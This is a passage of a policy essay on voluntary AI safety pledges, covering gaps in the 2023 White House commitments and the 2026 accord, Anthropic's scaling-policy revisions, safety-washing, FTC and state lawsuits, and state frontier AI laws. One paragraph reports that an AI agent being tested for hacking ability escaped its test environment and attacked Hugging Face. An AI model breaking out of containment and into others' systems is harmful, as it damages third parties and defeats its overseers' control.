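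If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the total is a poor guide, and raising the last company from 0 to 2 may be worth more than holding the first three at 7. A low common level doesn't stop the company that would accept 9 from doing so on its own. But it does damage if companies, voters or lawmakers start to treat 2 as enough.

A company's limit can also depend on what its competitors do. A company that would accept only 3 while others cut corners might accept 5 if all of them were held to it, so a joint pledge could in principle go further than its signatories would alone. But each company would have to trust the others to keep their word, and it has little reason to if the pledge carries no penalties. Pressure from the host government might also raise the limits, because some companies would accept an unwelcome duty to avoid being left out of a White House ceremony.

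Vague wording is an easier way to get six signatures. If the text calls for "robust" controls, the companies at 9 and 2 can each take that to mean their own level. The public may then think the widely signed pledge is also demanding.

In the survey experiments, support for regulation fell most when the whole industry joined a pledge. If getting every company to join also requires a weaker pledge, then among the pledges that companies would actually sign, the weakest are the best able to displace a law. This part of the critics' case depends on two claims that are not equally well supported. The first rests on experiments, although a later repeat with the general public found little or no effect. The second rests on an assumption about how much companies differ. If the six companies' limits had been 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6, a pledge by all of them would have stood at 6. Outsiders don't know AI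 companies' real limits and have to infer them from what the companies sign and what they do separately.

### Gaps in the text of 2023

The clearest sign of a reluctant signatory's influence on the 2023 commitments is that they have no rule on when to release model weights, an issue on which Meta differed from most of the other companies. Ee and O'Brien point out that companies promised to release weights "only when intended" but did not say how they should decide. That wording protects against theft but leaves every company's release policy unchanged.

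Other gaps are harder to attribute to one company. The companies promised to mark AI-generated images and sound but not AI-generated writing. Ee and O'Brien note that marking text is technically difficult, and they could not tell whether that difficulty or politics explained the omission. The companies also didn't promise to brief senior managers on red-teaming results before a release, or to let outsiders test the final version of a model instead of an earlier one. Perhaps none of the seven wanted those duties, in which case a smaller group would have left them out too.

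Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to develop best practices and support standardised independent testing. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. This roughly matches the example, in which the more willing companies take on further work in a smaller group, though founding a forum is a much smaller commitment than accepting a strict duty.

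### From the 2023 text to the 2026 text

If the standard had simply hardened, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would look much like the commitments of three years earlier. It doesn't. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of its four layers, which can be set against the White House's list from 2023:

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
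| Testing and monitoring | Red-teaming before release | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and use |
| Outside experts | Try to find faults in the model | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Hacking | Test whether a model could help attackers | Also prevent the model itself from breaking into systems |
| Oversight inside the company | No specific structure | An internal team and an independent board committee |
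| Model weights | Protect them from theft, including by insiders | No specific duty |
| Public reporting | Publish what new models can and cannot do | None |
| AI-generated images and sound | Develop ways to mark them | None |
| Sharing information | With other companies, governments and researchers | Regular meetings among the signatories |
| Bias and privacy | Prioritise research on them | None |

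The 2026 text is more detailed than the 2023 commitments on how a company supervises itself, but less detailed on what outsiders get to see. The loss of public reporting matters most for regulation, because lawmakers can't easily tell whether a pledge is enough if the company doesn't publish the results. The 2023 commitments were never formally withdrawn, so companies that signed both texts have not necessarily given up the older duties. xAI was not among the sixteen signatories of the 2023 text, so it never made the White House promises that the 2026 text leaves out.

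The accord also has far fewer signatories than the earlier pledge, with only six. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir among the companies whose executives attended without signing. Microsoft and Palantir had both joined the earlier pledge. A smaller group ought to be able to agree on more, and the new audit and board duties fit that expectation, but the removal of items from the earlier pledge does not. There is no evidence that the companies outside the accord found it too strict, and some may not have been asked to sign.

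How demanding the accord becomes depends largely on work the companies have yet to do. Business Standard notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. It leaves standards to the signatories' regular meetings, which could raise them over time but could also settle on low ones again, because any company can refuse to adopt a standard it dislikes.

### What the signatories were already doing

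A pledge has depth only if it requires more than companies would do anyway. Anthropic had described most of the accord's structure seven months earlier in version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under that version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it, and the board receives the report with their comments. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures.

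Some of these terms are stricter than the accord's. When Anthropic has to commission a full outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but doesn't define independence or require anyone to publish the results.

On one point, the accord may require more of Anthropic than the company's own policy does. Anthropic's annual check covers procedure, not whether the safeguards work. Its full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the company has removed important information from the public version. In February, Anthropic (2026) said its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running trials. The accord's outside assessment of whether controls work has no such threshold.

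In August, the signatories had also accepted a voluntary scheme for government examination of new models. Nolan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the White House meeting that produced it. The September accord contains no government access, perhaps because the August scheme already covered it. Even so, a lawmaker who assumed the accord covered everything the industry would tolerate would require too little.

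### How an early promise can weaken a later law

A low common standard does little lasting harm if lawmakers soon replace it with a higher one, but *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) gives a reason to doubt that they will. In its model, two firms sell products of different quality, and a regulator sets a minimum quality. If the firm with the better product can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a lower minimum and society ends up worse off.

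A textbook market of this kind shows how that can happen. Suppose buyers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and developing a product of quality q costs a firm q²/2. A regulator that cares about both buyers and firms does best by raising the minimum quality until the weaker firm can only just stay in business.

If the better firm chooses its quality before the regulator sets a minimum, it chooses a quality about 8% lower than it would with a minimum already in place. The two products are then more alike, so the firms compete harder on price, and the weaker firm could no longer survive under the original minimum. The regulator therefore sets the minimum about 2% lower. The better firm's profit rises by about 1%, and the combined gain to buyers and firms falls by about 4%.

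The regulator in this example is diligent and independent of industry. It makes the best choice left after the leading firm has acted, and the leading firm knows that it will. In AI, a regulator might likewise hesitate to demand a different kind of testing once the leading companies have spent heavily on their own tests.

The comparison has limits, because buyers in the model can see quality and pay for it, whereas few customers can judge whether a developer has protected its model weights. The model also requires the firm's commitment to be hard to reverse, which most AI promises are not. In Denicolò's signalling model, by contrast, early restraint shows the regulator that compliance is affordable and leads to a stricter rule. Which effect dominates depends partly on how much the regulator still has to learn about costs. Regulators have a lot to learn about the cost of AI safety measures,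 so Denicolò's effect is more likely to dominate, provided that companies disclose those costs.

Lutz and colleagues also warn about long delays between a legislature's mandate and the standard that implements it, since firms can use the time to commit themselves first. Senator Warner's bill would have created such a delay by leaving technical standards to a new board. A legislature can shorten the delay by writing the main duties into the statute or setting the board a short deadline.

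Routine may also help lock in a standard. Once a company has hired an internal team and an auditor and taught a board committee to read a certain kind of report, all of these people have a reason to defend the format. A lawmaker who wants something different then has to argue for scrapping arrangements that seem to work. Vague wording also helps a standard survive, because a promise of "robust controls" rarely becomes clearly out of date.

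There is little direct evidence so far that the format of voluntary AI policies shapes the format of legal requirements. Anthropic's practice is slight evidence against it, since the company handles legal duties that go beyond its policy in separate documents. But keeping two sets of documents is a nuisance, which gives a company some reason to lobby for a law that matches the format it already uses.

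### When a promise gets weaker

A pledge can also erode, meaning that a company lowers the standard it promised. Erosion differs from ossification, in which the standard stays the same while the technology changes. Regular review helps against ossification, but it can make erosion worse because each revision is a chance to remove a duty.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest case. The first version, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

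Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause back to the first version. There, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

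Under the new terms, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

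In the second situation, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if "all" its competitors are careful, which brings back the problem of the lowest common denominator. One careless competitor, which never signed the policy, is enough to release Anthropic from that duty, even if every other company is careful.

Anthropic also weakened other promises about the future. It moved protecting model weights against theft by well-equipped states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Its old policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy doesn't require one at that point, and its next threshold for automated research is much higher, at compressing two years of progress into one.

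Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic gives several reasons. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to developers with weaker protection, which could leave the world less safe. The danger thresholds were also ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security for model weights is not currently achievable. Semafor's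 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with safeguards no company could manage alone, and it names an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the causes of the change. On that account, the lack of law weakened the pledge rather than being the result of crowding out. But a company trying to forestall a law would have relaxed its promise at the same time, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the timing.

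In its new policy, Anthropic says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough, possibly through national regulation. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for stronger rules. They are right, because a company that says it would lose too much by being careful alone has made one of the best arguments for binding its competitors by law.

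Opinions differ on whether the revision was an honest correction or a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the company as basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Both views can be right, because the new policy may describe Anthropic's intentions more accurately while giving the public fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

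Anthropic lists four further revisions to its policy between April and July 2026, which makes nine versions in less than three years. Critics who say that voluntary standards stay low need to distinguish joint pledges, which companies rarely reopen, from individual companies' policies, which can quickly become stricter or weaker.

### Companies that go further than the common text

One company's policy can raise standards at others without a joint agreement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Each company could copy as much as it liked without the consent of the least willing one. Anthropic tries to encourage this in its new policy by promising to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar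 or lower cost. But it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic made a more demanding commitment shortly before the accord. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which the company committed to letting outside evaluators work within it, regardless of what others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

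Seventeen days later both companies signed an accord that requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, who need not be embedded. Two of the six signatories had thus publicly accepted more than the accord requires, as one would expect if the others set its standard. But the White House may have preferred a one-page statement with few details, so the gap doesn't prove that another company objected.

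Companies may be more likely to keep the promise to admit evaluators than the promise to pause. The promise to pause required Anthropic to act in a future crisis, at great cost, and nobody could check beforehand whether it would. Evaluators know whether they have access, and they can complain if they lose it, unless their contracts forbid them to. The example of two companies also puts some pressure on Google, Meta and xAI to explain why they haven't done the same.

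However, companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like its Risk Reports. A competitor that had copied the promise to pause can now justify dropping it by pointing to Anthropic, which made the promise first.

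## Safety-washing and the gap between promise and conduct

The critics' third premise, the charge of safety-washing, concerns companies that leave a promise in place but look safer than their conduct warrants. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, by contrast, it published the new policy, so readers could see what had changed.

To prove safety-washing, critics have to show that a company's conduct fell short of its promise, that an audience believed the promise, and that the company benefited from that belief. If there is no shortfall, the company is as safe as it claims to be. A promise that nobody believes can't reassure voters or delay a law, and a company that gains nothing has little reason to mislead anyone.

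### Failed promises, vague promises and misleading benchmarks

A developer that promises to protect its model weights, spends heavily on security and still loses them to thieves has failed to keep a sincere promise. It would be safety-washing if the developer kept advertising the same protection after learning of the theft.

Vague promises are harder to judge. In 2023 the companies promised in general terms to protect children, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, could mean stopping a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use it. A company that does either can claim to have kept its word. The researchers gave Meta credit for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A parent who reads more into such a promise than the company meant may be badly mistaken about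 the product, but outsiders will struggle to prove that the company broke its promise.

Some AI researchers also use "safety-washing" for a problem with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models. If scores on a supposed safety test rise whenever models become generally more capable, a developer can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. A developer can do this while keeping all its promises, so this complaint is separate from the one about pledges.

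### What companies could show for the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most thorough attempt to measure the gap. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledge's own wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched what the company had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of the disagreements, so even careful readers couldn't always tell what a company had promised.

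The average score was 53%, but OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Apple had about five months between signing and the cut-off, but the September group had more than 15. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. If so, the pledge explains less of the high scores, because those companies might have done much the same without it.

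Scores also varied from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Wang and colleagues give the last figure as 17% in their abstract. The difference depends on whether Palantir gets full marks or none, and their company-by-company scores support the higher figure. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

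All 16 companies had described what their models can do, but only five had published safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, so companies would probably do that without a pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered all the dangers named in the pledge. They were also the only two that could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

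A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company may protect its model weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them.

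The scores can also be too high. Because the researchers relied on companies' own documents, a company could earn points by exaggerating its precautions. The method is therefore better at finding companies that can't show they kept a promise than at catching those that falsely claim they did.

The cases in the study closest to safety-washing are those in which a company publicly said it had kept a promise and the researchers disagreed. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Both claims may have given readers too favourable an impression. But Meta could reasonably have read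 the commitment differently, and Salesforce's programme may have covered its AI systems anyway.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a company can carry out work it promised and still cause harm. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, which the 2023 pledge had asked companies to examine, when an agent escaped the test environment. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, relying on press reports, accused the company of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. They told it to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. If they are right, OpenAI was careless, but the pledge has no rule on containing tests, so it is hard to say which promise the company broke.

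### Watermarks as cheap reassurance

Watermarking means hiding a signal in AI-generated material so that software can later identify its source. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* explains why a company might promise a watermark and then implement it badly. Announcing a watermark improves the company's reputation even if nobody outside can test it, while making it reliable and open to testing is expensive and risky. A freely available detector can help people remove or forge the mark, while a restricted one requires secure systems to manage access. Users who dislike marked material may also switch to a competitor.

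With no agreed standard, a company can choose a weak method and still advertise that it watermarks its output. In a small test of methods from Google and Meta, the researchers generated five items of each type, made two altered versions of each and checked whether the mark was still detectable:

| Type of material | Originals detected | Altered versions detected | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 | Paraphrase, summary |
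| Sound | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 | Change of speed, added noise |
| Images | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | Compression, added noise |
| Video | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 | Change of speed, added noise |

The 2023 commitments did not cover text, so the results for sound are more relevant. The companies promised "robust" ways of marking sound and images but did not define the word. A mark that disappears when a listener speeds up the recording is arguably not robust, but the company could reply that it never promised the mark would survive that.

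The results for images and video count against the idea that watermarks are generally for show. The researchers also had to test openly available models instead of the companies' consumer products, and they tested only five items of each type. Still, the audio results are a reason to be careful with the 92% score for this promise in Wang and colleagues' study. Many companies earned their points automatically because they don't make image or audio generators. The eight that do averaged 84%, and Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of a marking system but didn't test how well the marks survive.

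Watermarking technology is limited, so a weak watermark isn't proof of bad faith. The European Union's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content doesn't specify a technique, since no single one yet has all the properties the law requires. A company might have an incentive to prefer a weak watermark, but nobody has shown that Google or Meta chose one for that reason.

### Who believed the promises

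There is more evidence that companies' conduct falls short of their pledges than that people believe the pledges. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the 2026 accord "sets forth expectations", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but he already opposed regulation, so his remark doesn't show that the accord changed his mind. Most registered voters still wanted more regulation after the signing.

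Customers are more likely to have relied on advertising than on promises made to governments. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. Such claims could affect whether a family uses a product. The complaint's account of the marketing relies on advertisements, web pages and social media posts, and does not mention the pledges made at the White House or in Seoul.

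Florida also alleges that deceit and the exploitation of users raised OpenAI's valuation from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, since many people pay for ChatGPT because they find it useful. To show that OpenAI benefited from its safety claims, someone would have to estimate how many customers or investors would have stayed away if they had known the truth.

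Investors have their own reason to care about a developer's safety record, since an accident can be expensive. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its application to list on the stock market, warned that a government investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The warning shows that the company considered the risk important enough to disclose, but not that anyone bought shares because of a pledge. Listing also makes safety claims riskier for a company, because investors can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares.

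### What lobbying shows about motive

If a company makes a public promise and then opposes a law that would require the same thing, critics have some reason to doubt the promise. In Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI promised to publish a safety framework. Three months later it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. However, the bill would also have allowed the state to sue developers over serious harm, and OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. A company can sincerely intend to follow its own safety plan and still oppose a law that would let a court judge whether it did.

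Watermarking is a milder example. When California lawmakers considered a bill on the origin of digital content, industry representatives warned that ordinary compression can remove the information identifying its source. The audio tests suggest that this concern was valid. But the same weakness should have made companies cautious about promising robust marks in 2023, and they were much more likely to mention it once they faced a possible legal duty.

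However, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies again called for stricter rules on advanced AI. Both cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. A company using its promises purely as a substitute for law would have little reason to call for stricter rules, unless it expected them to hurt its competitors more. The pauses are also better evidence of sincerity than signing a pledge, because they delay products that the companies want to sell.

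So far, critics have mostly inferred intent from incentives and from gaps in what companies disclose. Internal documents would be much stronger evidence. Florida quotes a 2017 note by an OpenAI executive that "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", written when the company presented itself as a non-profit. That note is about corporate structure, but a similar note about a safety promise, written before the company made the promise, would be strong evidence of safety-washing.

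### When a broken promise breaks the law

Defenders of pledges reply that a public promise gives the authorities something to enforce. To treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that the company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that any particular customer believed the claim, so in this respect the legal case is easier to make than the critics' charge.

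An FTC investigation usually begins with demands for documents and testimony. If the agency concludes that a company broke the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge or, in some circumstances, a federal court. Most companies settle by accepting an order not to repeat the deception. These orders often last 20 years and may require outside audits, and breaking one can lead to large fines. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

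A company's first FTC deception case normally brings no fine unless the company also broke a more specific rule. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. A company that breaks an AI pledge might therefore face no penalty until it settles the first case and then misleads people again. That process is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

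Consumer law also works much better for some safety promises than for others, and it is weakest on the catastrophic risks that frontier pledges are supposed to reduce. A parent choosing a chatbot may care a great deal about a promise to protect children, but hardly anyone chooses one because of how its maker stores model weights. The FTC would therefore have difficulty showing that a false promise about weights affected customers' decisions, even though stolen weights could harm people who have never used the product.

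The wording of a pledge can be another obstacle, because a company that promised to do something may have planned to do it and later changed its mind. Breaking the promise therefore doesn't show that it was false at the start. The case is much stronger if the company keeps repeating the promise after it stops acting on it, but the company can protect itself by publishing a revised policy before it changes its conduct.

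Even if the FTC wins, an order that forbids misleading claims doesn't necessarily make a company safer. A developer that falsely claims to test every model could start testing them all or stop making the claim, and the second option is cheaper. Enforcement may also encourage companies to write vaguer pledges, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise one.

The companies that signed the 2026 accord have since made some promises that outsiders could check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by the end of December will plainly have missed its deadline, but if it misses the January target, it can still say that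 it tried.

### The investigations of 2026

On 30 September, the day after OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including these two (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation was already months old, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, so the accord did not prompt it. Within about two weeks of signing, both companies received formal demands for information, which is some evidence against the worry that regulators go easier on companies that make pledges.

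The FTC's demands, sent on 14 October, each ran to more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that they covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told the public with what the companies knew. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. As of early November, the agency had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

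The FTC is looking at unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice can be unfair, whatever the company promised, if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An unfairness case over an AI agent that broke into someone's systems would show that existing law can reach AI developers, but not that pledges make them accountable. To show that, defenders of pledges need a deception case based on a company's promise.

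The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up in October to oversee AI policy. An official who works with companies on voluntary safety measures may know their practices well, but he may also be reluctant to accuse them of deceiving the public. The demands for documents suggest he is willing to investigate them, and any settlement will show how much he is willing to require of them.

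States can act without waiting for the FTC. Eight of them filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The allegation is close to a charge of safety-washing, although no court has ruled on it yet. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

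State remedies can be harsher than the FTC's. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the eight states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Arkansas is also asking for limits on advanced AI testing and on the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Such limits would change the company's conduct as well as its advertising.

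PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued in June, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and OpenAI's gains from the alleged deception. The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $500,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court treated 50 misleading advertisements as 50 violations, but $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million users.

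Heavy penalties could discourage companies from making false claims, but also from revealing failures. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the developers' own disclosures and from outside groups they allowed to investigate. One of those groups, METR, is now part of the FTC's investigation. If voluntary openness leads mainly to subpoenas, companies may prefer to keep quiet. In October the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report safety incidents immediately. If the government can enforce that requirement, investigators will depend less on voluntary disclosure.

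## Laws built from the companies' own pledges

A state can write companies' safety promises into a statute and punish those that break them, instead of relying on consumer law. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety. The law mainly requires companies to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, much as sixteen companies had promised to do in Seoul sixteen months earlier. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the three laws are the best evidence for the baseline effect.

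California's lawmakers used the companies' voluntary safety practices to argue for a law, although critics of pledges expect such practices to weaken the case for one. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. But it adds that not all developers report consistently and fully enough to protect the public, so reporting has to be mandatory.

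### From promise to statute

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but its main duties and all its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws follow the same template.

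| Duty | Voluntary source | California, from 1 January 2026 | Maximum fine in California | New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Section 22757.12(a): write, publish and follow one | $1 million per violation | Similar duty |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Red-teaming (2023), risk thresholds (2024) | Section 22757.12(a) and (c): describe the method and publish a summary of the results | $1 million per violation | Similar duty |
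| Report safety incidents | General promise to share information on risks, 2023 | Section 22757.13(c): within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Within 72 hours; in Illinois, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Outside red-teaming (2023), Anthropic's own policy | No duty; section 22757.12(a)(5) only asks how the company uses outside assessors | None | Illinois only: every year from 1 January 2028 |

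New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, but lawmakers later amended it.

States had the least trouble legislating duties that companies were already performing. The requirement to report incidents by a deadline was new, since the 2023 pledge contained only a general promise to share information. Audit requirements took the longest to enact. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, bills in both New York and California included outside evaluation at some stage but lost it before they became law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois was the first state to keep the requirement.

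The audit duty is also the least based on pledges. California lawmakers had proposed compulsory audits in 2024, and no joint pledge included an outside auditor until the White House accord, which came 12 weeks after the Illinois law. Large developers will need a yearly audit in Illinois from January 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026. For signatories covered by the Illinois law, the accord mostly brings forward by a year a step they would have had to take anyway.

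### How a pledge helps a bill along

Wildeford wants a practice to be tried voluntarily before it becomes law, and the objections to SB 53 suggest that safety frameworks had passed that trial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, quotes at length from a letter by three business associations. The associations complain that the bill exempts smaller developers, puts trade secrets at risk and allows a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They don't claim that companies can't write safety frameworks, which would have been hard to argue because the leading developers had already published theirs.

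Pledges also produce documents that a law can refer to. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. When developers release a new model, they can meet their reporting duty with a system card, the document in which many already describe a model's abilities and test results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois accepts system cards too. This keeps compliance costs low, but it also lets each company choose its own format. The California committee warned that such documents vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. SB 53 sets no standard format, although the legislature found that the public needed "standardized" reporting.

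A company that keeps its pledge takes precautions that its competitors can skip, so it has a reason to want a law that binds them too. Anthropic made this argument in its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee reprints. Without a law, it wrote, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also presents SB 53 as a way to create a level playing field. The law did this only in part. It makes Anthropic's large competitors publish safety rules, but those rules don't have to be as strict as Anthropic's. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, citing competition as one of its reasons.

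Pledges can also help people who sue a developer for negligence. Wildeford summarises a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on three kinds of case that existing law might already cover:

- careless development, for example of an AI system that creates a destructive computer worm;
- a system that pursues its goals in harmful ways;
- a failure to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

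SB 53 requires every large developer to publish its framework, which makes it easier for a court to compare a developer with its competitors. Victims of a computer worm, for example, could show that the developer had skipped a test its competitors run. But if all developers run the same shallow test, the comparison helps the developer. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, although it leaves developers' other legal duties in place.

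Safety frameworks went from voluntary practice to law in two years, between Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 and the day the governor signed SB 53. Wildeford feared this route would be too slow for AI.

### What California lost after the veto

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which Senator Wiener then used in SB 53. Over the summer of 2025, lawmakers strengthened the new bill, then weakened it. The July column shows SB 53 with the changes the Assembly committee proposed that month.

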